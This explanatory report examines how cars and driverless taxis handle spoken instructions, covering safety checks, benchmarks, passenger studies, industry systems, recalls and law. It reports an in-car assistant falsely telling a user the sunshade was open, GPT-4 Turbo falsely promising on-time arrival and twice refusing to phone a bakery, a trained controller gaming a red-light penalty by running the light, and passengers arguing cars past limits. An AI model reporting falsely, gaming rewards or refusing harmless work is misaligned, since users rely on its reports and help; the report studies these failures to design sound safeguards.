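Ismail reports that most of the cars refused a direct request to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vague request about "all lights". Their software probably checked what the driver asked for rather than what the command would do. It would be safer to put the check at the headlight control itself, so that it applies whether the command to switch off came from a clear sentence, a vague one, a touchscreen or a shortcut called "good night".

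Gasgoo describes a more elaborate version called a "safety gate". The software checks the car's speed, whether it is moving, and whether it is day or night. If the combination is dangerous, it refuses the instruction or asks for a second confirmation. Lynk & Co's new rule depends only on whether the car is moving. This is cruder, but entering a tunnel or having a dirty light sensor can't make it fail.

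### From permitted actions to confirmation

A self-driving car needs the same kind of protection for a much longer list of actions. Designers can arrange the checks so that the quickest come first:

| Check | What it would stop | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action permitted? | Switching off the airbags | A permitted action that nobody asked for |
| Is the number within its bounds? | A top speed of 900 km/h instead of 90 | 50 km/h instead of 15 |
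| Does the state of the vehicle allow it? | Headlights off, or doors open, at 100 km/h | Doors open at the kerb as a cyclist arrives |
| Is the planned path clear and legal? | A turn across an oncoming lorry | A legal turn onto the wrong road |
| Does the passenger confirm it? | The wrong road, if the passenger is listening | The wrong road, if the passenger says "yes" out of habit |

A validation layer like the one in Munich handles the first two. They require only the command and a list, but they miss many mistakes. "Slow down to fifteen" can easily become "slow down to fifty", and 50 km/h is a normal speed. If the car is doing 40 km/h, one more line of software would catch this error by rejecting any command to "slow down" to a higher speed.

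The third check has to run at the moment the car acts, because a car that was in Park when the passenger began to speak may be moving two seconds later.

For the fourth, the driving system plans the manoeuvre, predicts where other road users will be, and rejects the plan if it would bring the car too close to them or break a traffic rule. Suppose a lane change would put the car 12 metres behind a van that is 8 metres per second slower. The time to collision is 12/8 = 1.5 seconds. If the minimum allowed is 2 seconds, the driving system rejects the lane change and waits for a better gap.

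As with the robot planner that adds up costs, such a minimum has to be a limit that nothing else can outweigh. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* describes a controller that learned to drive in simulation by collecting points. When the passenger has asked for speed, the controller earns up to 3 points at each step for driving close to the speed limit. If the time to collision, *t*, drops below 2 seconds, it loses 2 × ln(2/*t*) points. At one second, it loses about 1.4 points, which is less than it can earn from speed. It loses far more points for a collision, so training strongly discourages collisions. But training of this kind only discourages close approaches, which a separate check could forbid.

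The same researchers found that traffic rules are hard to teach with points. They first penalised the controller for failing to brake within a set distance of a red light, but it stopped too early when the distance was long, and learned to avoid the penalty and run the light when it was short. They then placed an imaginary car at the stop line whenever the light was yellow or red, or a pedestrian was crossing. The controller had already learned to stop behind cars, so it stopped there too.

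None of these checks catches a legal turn onto the wrong road. If a passenger wants the turning after the church and the software picks the one before it, the action is still on the list, the speed is sensible, the road is open and no cyclist is in the way. The checks compare the software's command with the car and the road, not with what the passenger meant, so only the passenger can spot the mistake.

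### Why the language model shouldn't do the checking

One option is to write the rules into the language model's prompt and let the model apply them. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), of BMW and Augsburg University, tested how well this works in *CAR-bench*. They had language models act as an in-car assistant with 58 functions to call and 19 rules to follow, while another language model played the user. One rule required the assistant to check the weather before opening the sunroof and, if it was raining, to get an explicit "yes" from the user first.

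GPT-5 completed 88% of the ordinary tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 66% in all three. It would check the weather on one attempt and skip the check on the next. The researchers conclude that models tend to put finishing the user's request ahead of following the rules. In more recent results on the CAR-bench website, the best model solved 93% of ordinary tasks at least once and 80% every time, and newer models may well have improved again. Even so, relying on the assistant to follow the rule that protects the headlights is a poor choice, because a few lines of ordinary software would apply it every time.

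The website also gives an example of a false report. The researchers had removed the function that opens the sunshade, which must be open before the sunroof moves. The assistant opened the sunroof anyway and told the user that the sunshade was fully open. The Munich system guards against this kind of mistake by waiting for Autoware's response before it replies.

The test was deliberately harsh because it made the model responsible for its own compliance. Kirmayr and colleagues expect a car sold to the public to have a separate layer of rules that checks actions affecting safety. The model could then propose an action, receive a reason if it was rejected, and try again.

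### Asking for a "yes"

The car should ask the passenger to confirm an instruction only after the other checks have passed, because confirmation is slow and there is no point in asking about something the car will refuse. Those checks have to keep running while the car waits for an answer, since a gap in the next lane may close before the passenger says "yes". *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) makes the more general point that safety limits on the vehicle must hold during the conversation as well as after the answer arrives.

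A useful confirmation question also describes what the car is about to do instead of merely repeating the instruction. If the Lynk & Co had asked "Turn off all the lights?", a driver thinking about the reading lights might have agreed, but "Turn off the headlights?" would almost certainly have got a "no".

The car can confirm an instruction by asking the passenger and waiting for a yes, or by announcing its plan and carrying on unless somebody objects. Waiting suits anything dangerous or hard to undo. An announcement suits most rerouting, because it causes no delay and a wrong turn is usually only a nuisance, but it works only if the passenger can recognise the mistake. A visitor who doesn't know the street names is unlikely to notice a mistake in "turning left into Mill Road", but could notice one in "left, before the church".

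If a taxi asks passengers to confirm every instruction, even a change of radio station, they will soon say "yes" without listening and may then confirm a wrong destination.

### Passengers who argue

A vehicle that refuses an instruction also has to deal with a passenger who still wants it carried out. In *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) put 14 people in a virtual-reality car. They had to collect their mother's birthday cake from a bakery that closed at 18:00, but the car's display gave an arrival time of 18:02. The car had no steering wheel and would not break the speed limit.

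Each person made the trip six times. On one trip, the car ignored their requests without replying. On the others, GPT-4 Turbo answered in one of five styles, such as being stubborn, changing the subject or appealing to the passenger's conscience. In the *transparent* style, it asked why the passenger was in a hurry and explained the risks. Eight people could have a real conversation with it, while the other six heard its first answer repeated.

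Most people first asked the car to go faster, then looked for ways around its refusal. Five of them bargained for just 2 or 5 km/h over the limit or argued that the road was empty. The researchers also recorded a claim that it was an emergency and another that the sign showed a higher limit.

People were most frustrated when the vehicle refused silently. They rated their frustration at 16.4 out of 21 after the silent trip and 10.0 after the transparent one, in which the vehicle explained its refusal. With no feedback, some felt ignored or thought that something had broken. Even after the transparent trip, 10 of the 14 people would have liked to take over the driving, compared with 13 after the silent one. The sample was small, and nobody in virtual reality can get hurt or lose a licence, so people may have been bolder than they would be on a road.

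GPT-4 Turbo also made mistakes. After a long discussion, it told one passenger to relax because they would arrive on time, which was impossible. The researchers had told it to play the part of a driver, and it twice refused to phone the bakery because calling while driving would be too dangerous. Phoning the bakery was the best idea anyone had, because it might have saved the cake without breaking the law.

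The simulation kept the car within the speed limit whatever the language model output, so no argument could make the car speed. This is a good arrangement for real cars too. Enough arguments may eventually get a model to follow an instruction to speed, but that matters much less if the model cannot raise the limit.

In a second experiment, people could take over from the car if they grew impatient. Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Psychological Conflict-Handling Strategies for Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 36 people make a similar trip in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers compared 11 ways of persuading them to leave the law-abiding car in charge, and none substantially increased compliance. Most of these methods had worked in getting people to leave a kitchen for a cleaning robot, perhaps because leaving a kitchen for a while is a smaller sacrifice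 than missing an appointment.

Explaining a refusal is therefore worthwhile because it makes the refusal less frustrating and may lead to an alternative, but it won't reliably change a passenger's mind. Good ratings don't prove that passengers accept the limits either, since Feng notes that such ratings can occur alongside attempts to get around a refusal.

Giving passengers a little control sometimes works better than arguing with them. Stampf and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people could abort the car's overtaking manoeuvre by holding the brake pedal or pressing a button. They felt about as much in control as with a full takeover, and preferred aborting to taking over. That choice was easy to grant because abandoning an overtaking manoeuvre is usually the cautious option, whereas the car had no such option to offer on the bakery trip.

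### "The light is green"

The passenger who misquoted the speed-limit sign was in effect correcting the car's perception, as is a passenger who says "the light is green" when the car's cameras detect a red light. The earlier bakery example shows that such a statement may be a tactic.

There is still a good case for listening to passengers. Perception software makes mistakes, and passengers know things that cameras can't detect. They may know, for example, that the car park gate opens only when a car is right in front of it, that the last member of the family is still climbing in, or that the smell in the back is smoke.

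The case against comes down to how often each side is wrong. The rule for combining the two is

odds after the remark = odds before × (chance of the remark if it is true / chance of the remark if it is false)

Suppose that when the cameras report a red light, the light is really green once in 10,000 times. If the car is stuck at a green light, half of all passengers say so. If the light really is red, one passenger in 1,000 still says that it is green. The odds that the light is green are then

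1/10,000 × (0.5 / 0.001) = 0.05

or one to twenty. A car that obeyed the remark would run a red light about 20 times for every time it escaped a needless wait, even though passengers are wrong at only one red light in 1,000. Sensors this good leave very few errors for a passenger to correct.

The odds are different for other perception problems. Suppose the car has stopped for an object in the road, and 30% of such objects turn out to be harmless, like the wind-blown bag that stopped one taxi in China. Suppose also that half of all passengers say the object is harmless when it is, and one in 100 says so when it is solid. The odds that a passenger who says this is right are then 0.3/0.7 × (0.5/0.01), or about 21 to one. All these numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own from recordings of trips, separately for each kind of remark.

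Even odds of 21 to one don't justify driving over the object at full speed. What the car does should also depend on what happens if the passenger is wrong:

| The passenger says | If the passenger is wrong | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "There's a cyclist on the right" | The trip takes a few seconds longer | Slow down and look again |
| "That's only a bag" | The car hits something solid | Look again, then creep around it |
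| "The light is green" | The car drives into crossing traffic | Stay put, look again and ask remote staff |

In each case, the remark is a reason for the car to check again, not to accept the remark as fact. At a traffic light, the software could compare images from several cameras, check which signal belongs to its lane, and check whether the cars beside it have started to move. Seegert and colleagues describe the passenger's words as extra information for the planner, but in their simulation the words alone overrode a red light.

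The table also reflects a compromise in which the car accepts requests for caution more readily than requests for risk. The car can usually act at once when a passenger asks for a longer gap, a lower speed or more room around a cyclist. If a passenger asks for a shorter gap, a higher speed or less room, the car should comply only within the limits it would keep anyway. The main effect of a misheard or dishonest instruction is therefore a delay.

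The wording of a request isn't enough to determine whether it is cautious. "Slow down" is risky halfway through joining a motorway, and "move over a bit" may take the car away from a lorry and towards a cyclist. The driving system can detect the lorry and the cyclist, so it has to judge whether the planned movement is safe.

### When "stop now" is dangerous

"Stop now" is the most cautious request in most places, but obeying it can cause a collision if another vehicle is close behind. Suppose a taxi is doing 50 km/h with a van 14 metres, or one second, behind it. The taxi brakes hard, at 6 m/s², and the van driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The van travels 21 metres at full speed in that time, 7 metres more than the gap, so it hits the taxi.

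If the taxi brakes at 3 m/s² instead, and the van driver reacts just as before, the van never gets closer than about 7 metres, but the taxi needs 32 metres to stop instead of 16. The extra distance matters little if the passenger feels sick, but it is far too long if the passenger has seen a child run out from between parked cars.

Where a car stops matters as much as the braking. A car that brakes immediately might stop on a level crossing, in a tunnel, in the middle of a junction or in a fast lane at night. A passenger who then opens the door is in more danger than before the car stopped.

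The simulated taxi in the points-based framework shows how easily a designer can overlook this. The researchers intended "stop" for emergencies, so the controller earns points for standing still and loses many for keeping or increasing its speed. Unlike the points for the other two requests, those for "stop" don't depend on traffic rules or collisions. The controller gets information about the vehicle in front but not the one behind. Limiting its braking to 3 m/s² helps, but it earns no more points for stopping at the kerb than on a pedestrian crossing.

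Refusing to stop is also unsafe, because the passenger may be having a heart attack or may have noticed an open door. A sensible response is to start slowing immediately, as gently as the traffic behind requires, while the driving system looks for the nearest acceptable place to stop. The car should also tell the passenger where it will stop, since hearing "Stopping after the tunnel, in 20 seconds" will do more to keep them in their seat than silence. If the passenger reports a fire, stopping in a live lane may become acceptable.

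### Who is allowed to give instructions

So far this report has called the speaker "the passenger", but several people may give the car instructions. Feng distinguishes three roles a person can have: supplying goals and preferences, answering the car's questions, and being the driver who may have to take control. Somebody in a driverless taxi has only the first two. People outside the vehicle are another group, and they usually have no relationship with it.

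According to most accounts of the Lynk & Co crash, the driver gave the command, but Gasgoo reports that a passenger did. If Gasgoo is right, the passenger switched off lights that the driver needed. A car that can tell which seat a voice came from could have accepted headlight commands only from the driver.

One possible division of authority looks like this:

| Speaker | What the car could accept | What it should not accept on that person's word alone |
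|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Routes, manoeuvres and settings | Switching off a protection |
| Adult rider in a taxi | Routes, stops and gentler driving | Overriding what the sensors report |
| Child travelling alone | A call for help | A new destination |
| Account holder who isn't in the car | The destination, or limits on a child's trip | A particular manoeuvre |
| Bystander | A warning to slow down or stop | Anything else |

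An account holder who pays for someone else's trip can't see the road and may want something different from the rider. A parent who books a ride home for a 12-year-old can reasonably prevent the child from changing the destination. But an adult rider should be able to end the trip and get out, even if someone else owns the account, since the rider may have good reason to get away from that person.

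A request to stop is harder to handle when it comes from a child, and the car first has to recognize that a child is speaking. The child may be ill or frightened, so ignoring the request would be wrong, but unlocking the doors beside a busy road would create a new danger. The best response is probably to slow down and connect the child to a member of staff.

The usual rule of following the newest instruction would let two riders who disagree send the car back and forth between lanes. It would be better for the car to keep to its current route and ask them to agree.

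The car should pay some attention to bystanders because they can see things it can't. Somebody who bangs on the window and shouts "Stop!" may have noticed a toddler behind the rear wheel, and if it's a practical joke, the car loses half a minute. The car should ignore the same person shouting "Go on, it's clear!" It could also mistake speech or signs that somebody has planted nearby for instructions.

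### Three per cent of a very large number

An error that a single passenger would hardly ever meet can be routine for a company. Suppose a taxi service provides 500,000 rides a week, and passengers give an instruction in one ride out of ten. If the software misreads 3% of instructions, as Seegert and colleagues' system did in their test, the service has

500,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 1,500

misread instructions a week for the later checks to handle. The test was small, and its margin of error stretches this from about 700 to 3,200.

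Whether the 1,500 mistakes are caught depends on their type. Suppose 300 would lead to something dangerous and the other 1,200 to something safe but unwanted, such as a legal turn onto the wrong road. If the checks on vehicle state and on the planned path stop 99% of the dangerous mistakes, 3 of those remain, along with all 1,200 of the others. If the car then announces its plan, and passengers notice and cancel 80% of the remaining mistakes, 240 people a week still go the wrong way, and a dangerous manoeuvre happens about once every 12 days.

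This calculation assumes that passengers are as likely to catch a mistake the other checks missed as any other mistake, which may not be true. Cabin noise that garbles an instruction can also drown out the announcement, and a passenger whose phone call the car mistook for an instruction isn't listening to the car. If passengers caught none of the 3 dangerous mistakes, 156 would get through each year instead of about 31. These figures exclude passengers who knowingly ask for something dangerous, because the software understands them correctly and their requests aren't among the 1,500.

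## What vehicles in service let people say, and what the rules require

A company can avoid most of these mistakes by letting people change very little by speech. Waymo has done this in its driverless taxis. Carmakers whose customers sit behind a steering wheel allow more:

| System | Cabin | Route | Manoeuvre | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Waymo's Ojai taxis | Yes | No | No | Can request a pull-over |
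| Grok in Tesla cars | Yes | Yes | Promised in June 2026 | Can add a stop to the route |
| Li Auto's assistant | Yes | Can find a destination | Speed, lane changes, short moves forward | "Pull over" |

Spoken instructions can change the most in cars with a supervising driver who can catch mistakes, and the least in self-driving taxis, where riders have the fewest other ways to correct the car.

### Waymo's assistant

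Waymo added Google's assistant Gemini to the Ojai, its purpose-built taxi, in August 2026. Riders press an icon on the screen and speak to change the air conditioning, ask about the journey, or learn the history of a monument they are passing. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience*, the assistant is still in beta and works independently of the company's driving system. It can pass on a request to pull over, but has no other control over the car's movement or route, and it doesn't receive real-time driving data.

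Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) adds that Gemini stays inactive until the rider chooses to use it. Having to press an icon to start it makes the car much less likely to mistake a phone call for an instruction, but the rider has to find the icon first.

Neither company explains the separation in these announcements, but a good reason for it is that Google can update Gemini as often as it likes, and Waymo only has to check that pull-over requests still work. If Gemini could also choose lanes and streets, any update might change how the car drives, and Waymo would have to test Gemini and the driving system together.

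The separation also limits the damage from a misheard sentence or from somebody who tricks the assistant. The worst driving command Gemini can pass on is an unwanted request to pull over, and the driving system still chooses where to stop.

In the Munich group's five categories, riders get some information and one form of mission control, but no cooperation or intervention. They can configure the cabin but not the driving. For example, a rider can ask for cooler air but not for a longer gap to the car in front.

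Gemini can't help a passenger who says "Not here, drop me past the lights" as the car pulls over, because pulling over is the only driving request it can pass on. The passenger has to move the drop-off point on a map instead, in the few seconds before the car reaches the kerb. A blind passenger would probably find this even harder.

Gemini also can't tell riders why the taxi has stopped in the middle of the road, because it has no live data to show whether the driving system has detected a cyclist or a plastic bag. If a rider asks, it should say it doesn't know. But a rider who has just had a fluent answer about a monument may expect one about the car too, and could easily believe a guess.

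### Tesla's Grok

Tesla has gradually given its assistant more control. When Tesla added Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, to its cars in July 2025, the chatbot issued no commands to the vehicle, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.26.4* (2025).

That December, Tesla released a beta version of Grok that could edit the route. Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* gives the example "Navigate to the grocery store, then pick up coffee, then head home". Drivers can also add, remove and reorder stops during the trip. If they have switched on Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the car follows the new route. By the summer of 2026, Grok could also make phone calls, play music, adjust the climate control and open the glovebox, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update*.

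A mistake in the route usually causes only a delay, but changing the route can soon require the car to change its manoeuvre. Suppose a driver adds a stop at a pharmacy around the next corner. If the corner is 200 metres away, a car at 50 km/h has about 14 seconds before it gets there, which is enough to prepare for the turn. If it is 30 metres away, the car barely has room to slow down, even if the software understands the request instantly. The navigation software should then choose a later turning, although the driver asked only for a destination and may not realise why the car is taking a longer route.

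Drivers have asked for more direct control. In June 2026, an X user asked Musk for a way to talk to the car as people do with an Uber driver. ArenaEV's *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok* quotes the user's examples, which included "Hey Grok, turn right here" and "Drop at entrance first, then park far away". Musk replied that this would be possible in about three months. ArenaEV notes that it was unclear how closely Tesla's version would match these requests.

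In July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, answered a similar request with "Working on it", according to IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能* (2026).

Tesla's spoken driving commands don't appear to have shipped by early December. Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to early-access users in late November. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) describes many new features, including a choice of parking options and a memory for speed cameras that the driver wants to ignore, but no spoken driving commands. Musk has promised a big release for December, according to *Tesla convierte FSD v15 en algo parecido a GTA 6* (Delgado, 2026), so the commands could arrive soon.

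One of the first drives with version 15 shows what speech could add. The screen showed the driver, Sawyer Merritt, which parking space the car had picked, but tapping a different one did nothing. Merritt had to switch to manual control, select the space and turn FSD back on before the car parked there, which took longer than saying "take the next one along" would have.

Corrections to where the car stops are apparently common. Electrek's *Tesla teases new FSD features* reports that Musk has called parking at the destination "by far the biggest reason people now intervene". At junctions, drivers can sometimes influence FSD's choice of road by putting the indicator on early. The indicator can't specify which house to stop at, but it doesn't require speech recognition.

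Spoken commands would also give drivers more mistakes to catch. Electrek cites crowdsourced data that put critical interventions at about one every 3,000 miles. A driver who gave one spoken driving instruction every 10 miles would give 300 over that distance. At the 3% error rate from the Munich test, the software would misinterpret 9 of them. Most of these errors would probably be harmless, but the driver would have to notice each one in time to judge whether it needed correcting.

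### Li Auto's driving commands

Li Auto has offered commands of this kind since August 2025, when it introduced its VLA in the i8, an electric SUV. 42how's *LI Auto i8 Launches* lists "pull over", "move forward 50 meters", "speed up" and "change to the right lane". The car can also store a driver's preferred speed for a particular road, such as 80 km/h.

"Move forward 50 meters" is a sensible command to offer because it contains a distance and no landmark, so the car doesn't have to work out which lights or which grey car the speaker means. A command like this could have helped the taxi rider who had to get out beside the guardrails.

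The vehicle still has to measure the 50 metres from where it was when the driver spoke, because at 50 km/h it could travel nearly half that distance while the software interprets the sentence.

The published demonstration was mostly at low speed. Shortly before the launch, 42how's journalists rode in a shuttle that travelled at about 10 km/h, mainly inside Li Auto's own park. It pulled over, turned and sped up in response to spoken instructions. The journalists found it steadier than an earlier test car, but "not astonishing". Following an instruction such as "change to the right lane" is much easier in a company park than in motorway traffic.

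Lang Xianpeng, who leads Li Auto's work on autonomous driving, told journalists in July 2025 that the company's customers had an accident about every 600,000 km when driving themselves and every 3.5 to 4 million km with driver assistance, roughly a sixfold difference. These figures predate the release of the VLA and cover assisted driving as a whole, so they don't show how often the car misunderstood a spoken command or what happened next.

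The comparison probably also makes the software look safer than it is. People tend to switch assistance on when the driving is easy and take over when something goes wrong, so drivers prevented some of the accidents that the software appears to have avoided.

Lang said that Li Auto had tested 40 million km in the first half of 2025, all but 20,000 km of it in simulation. A simulator is useful for repeating a pull-over thousands of times with different traffic, but the company needs recordings of real people to learn what a parent says when the car misses the school gate.

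### Suggestions from remote staff

A driverless taxi that takes almost no driving instructions from its rider can still get help from people outside. Waymo's remote assistance works like this, according to Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*:

1. The car meets an unusual situation and sends a request to a member of staff.
2. The staff member looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras.
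3. They answer the car's question, choose a lane, or propose a path for it to consider.
4. The driving system combines this with its own information and decides what to do.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that these staff "do not remotely drive the vehicles". Tesla's Lars Moravy told the same hearing that the controls for going, stopping and steering in Tesla's cars are in a central layer that nobody can reach from outside.

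The car's own checks ultimately determine what it does, as in the Munich group's cooperation category. Tangermann reasonably argues that remote staff still make major decisions about where the car goes next. A driving system could avoid every other vehicle and still follow a bad suggestion into a closed street.

Senator Ed Markey objected that some of the staff work overseas, including in the Philippines, that hackers might exploit the connection, and that the information the staff receive could be out of date. Waymo replied that all the staff must have a driving licence and pass checks on their driving record.

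Remote assistance also has the stale-instruction problem. If the video takes one second to arrive and the staff member takes five seconds to answer, the answer is based on a scene that is six seconds old. This hardly matters for a taxi waiting behind a parked lorry, but a car travelling at 50 km/h would have moved 83 metres. Remote assistance therefore works best when the car has already stopped or can afford to wait.

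Staff are in some ways a better source of instructions than a passenger, because they are trained, can look through several cameras, and aren't in a hurry to get somewhere. But passengers notice things that cameras miss, so a taxi could send a passenger's remark, such as "It's only a bag", to staff with the video so that they can check it.

### Waymo's November 2026 recall

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls because its cars had sometimes failed to follow directions that people outside the car gave with cones, patrol cars and hand signals. Neither recall involved the Gemini assistant.

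In the United States, a *recall* is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, which the manufacturer can often fix with a software update while the cars stay in service. Two recalls that Waymo issued on the same day covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The first concerned closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Earlier in the year, it had recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to CBS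 News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The company had eleven incidents in 40 days, or one every three or four days. That is a small number for a fleet of this size, about one for every 400 cars, but each incident put a driverless car where road workers expected no cars.

Another Waymo tried to get past a *rolling roadblock*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California's highway police sometimes drive slowly across all the lanes with their lights flashing, to hold traffic back from an accident or debris. Nearly all drivers stay behind the police, even without a sign. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake before the police blocked it. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country.

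The second recall concerned junctions where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. Rivers reports that the cars failed to *stay* stopped for the police. This suggests a car could notice a raised hand and still misjudge how long the instruction lasted. An officer's "stop" lasts until the officer waves the car on, even if the light turns green or a van hides the officer.

Hogan raises some harder cases. The person waving might not be an officer, or an officer might direct the car onto a road where its operator doesn't allow it to drive.

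According to Rivers, by 30 November Waymo had used software to fix one of the two problems and was still working on a permanent fix for the other. It kept its cars off freeways as a temporary fix for the closed lanes. Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The cars could have these problems and still have a low crash rate, because most driving involves no officers or closed lanes.

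The rule that a person's word should never override a red light needs an exception for officers directing traffic. A driverless car has to obey an officer who waves it through a red light, but not a passenger who says "The light is green", because the passenger has no authority over the junction. The car therefore needs to recognise who is giving an instruction as well as what it means.

### Rules in force and rules in draft

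Most of the rules that affect spoken instructions were written for switches, steering wheels and telephones. The main ones are:

| Rule | Status | Effect on spoken instructions |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 79, on steering | In force | The driver must operate the indicator by hand to start an assisted lane change |
| UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance | In force since September 2024 | The system must check that the driver is paying attention |
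| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Would set common safety requirements for cars that drive themselves |
| California's rules for driverless cars | In force | Riders and remote staff must be able to talk to each other if the car fails |
| California's AB 1777 | In force since July 2026 | Emergency workers must be able to talk to a remote human operator |
| China's revised standard on vehicle controls | Published as a draft in February 2026 | Would require physical controls for important functions |

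UN regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other places, but not in the United States or China. Under Regulation 79, a driver who says "change lane" still has to move the indicator. Newer systems can qualify under Regulation 171 instead, which allows a wider range of assisted manoeuvres. Regulation 171 focuses on the driver's attention, and speech is poor evidence of attention because a driver can say "turn right here" while looking at a phone.

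A UN working group approved the draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote in June. UN regulations come into force at least six months after adoption, so this one can't yet bind any carmaker. The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require a way for the people inside to request a stop, which can be a button or a microphone.

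US federal safety standards contain no specific test for spoken driving commands, and they don't require driverless taxis to offer riders a voice link. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls and the crash reports it has required from companies since 2021.

Before a driverless car can carry people in California, the company must have a link that lets remote staff and passengers talk to each other if a failure endangers the passengers or stops the car from working properly. A separate state agency, which licenses taxi services, requires a passenger safety plan. Neither rule requires the company to let riders choose a street or stopping place by voice.

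AB 1777 gives emergency officials and police more authority over a driverless car than its riders have. A firefighter standing next to the car must be able to speak to a remote human operator through a device on it. Emergency officials can also send the company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or stay away. The law therefore already requires companies to reroute cars on instruction, which doesn't need a language model. Police can send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law.

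In China, the draft standard on controls would require physical switches for functions such as the indicators, hazard lights and gear selection, though carmakers could also offer voice control. A switch would let drivers undo a mistake quickly, as the driver in the Lynk & Co crash needed to. A separate draft, which the government published in September 2025, would set safety requirements for driver assistance, including checks on whether the driver is paying attention.

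Since February 2025, China has required carmakers to file software updates with the government before sending them to cars. This includes updates that add a new spoken driving command.

### Who is responsible for a crash

None of these rules assigns responsibility for a spoken instruction as such. The answer depends mainly on who was supposed to be driving.

If a driver using a Level 2 system says "turn right here" and the car turns into a cyclist, the driver is usually responsible because they were supervising, whether or not the software understood the instruction. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.200*, warn drivers to remain attentive and state that FSD doesn't make the car autonomous.

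A warning doesn't always protect the manufacturer. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its older driver assistance system, even though the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The case didn't involve speech, but an injured cyclist could make a similar argument if the software had interpreted "don't turn right" as "turn right", or if the car had no check for cyclists before carrying out a spoken instruction to turn.

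According to Tesla's *Voice Commands*, passengers as well as the driver can give voice commands when the assistant is active. If a passenger's instruction sends a supervised car the wrong way, the driver still has to correct it. A court might also blame a passenger who deliberately caused the danger, but the driver couldn't rely on that.

In a driverless taxi, the rider isn't driving, and the company has chosen which requests the car will accept. If a rider says "pull over" and the car stops in a cyclist's path, the company is the obvious one to hold responsible. Riders are still responsible for their own actions. California law, for example, prohibits opening a car door into traffic unless it is reasonably safe, so a rider who opens a door unsafely may be liable even if the car stopped in a good place.

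Shenzhen, one of the first Chinese cities to write rules on this, makes a similar distinction. If a self-driving car is at fault in a crash, the driver pays if there is one, and otherwise the owner or operator pays. Whoever pays can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, which will make claims against manufacturers easier by letting courts treat a faulty voice assistant much like a faulty brake. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

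Responsibility for the same spoken command could therefore shift from the driver to Tesla. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla now promises unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027. If nobody has to watch the road, Tesla can't so easily blame a driver for failing to stop a bad turn. It would have more reason to restrict what people can say, as Waymo does.

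Whoever is responsible, someone has to establish whether the driver said the wrong thing, the speech recogniser missed a word, or the car interpreted the instruction correctly but turned without checking that the road was clear. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, requires them to record events such as the system switching on and the driver taking over, but not what anyone said.

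Privacy protections can make this harder. On its *Grok* page, Tesla promises that conversations remain anonymous to Tesla and aren't linked to the driver or the vehicle. The page dates from before Grok could issue commands, when there was little reason to want conversations to be traceable. If the same promise applies to driving commands, an injured person could be unable to show that the car had misheard.

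The car could address this by keeping the last minute of spoken instructions in its own memory, along with the resulting commands and the outcome of each safety check, and overwriting them unless there is a crash. Dashboard cameras already work in much the same way. The spoken instructions are needed because a log of commands alone would show "turn right" whether or not the driver had said it.
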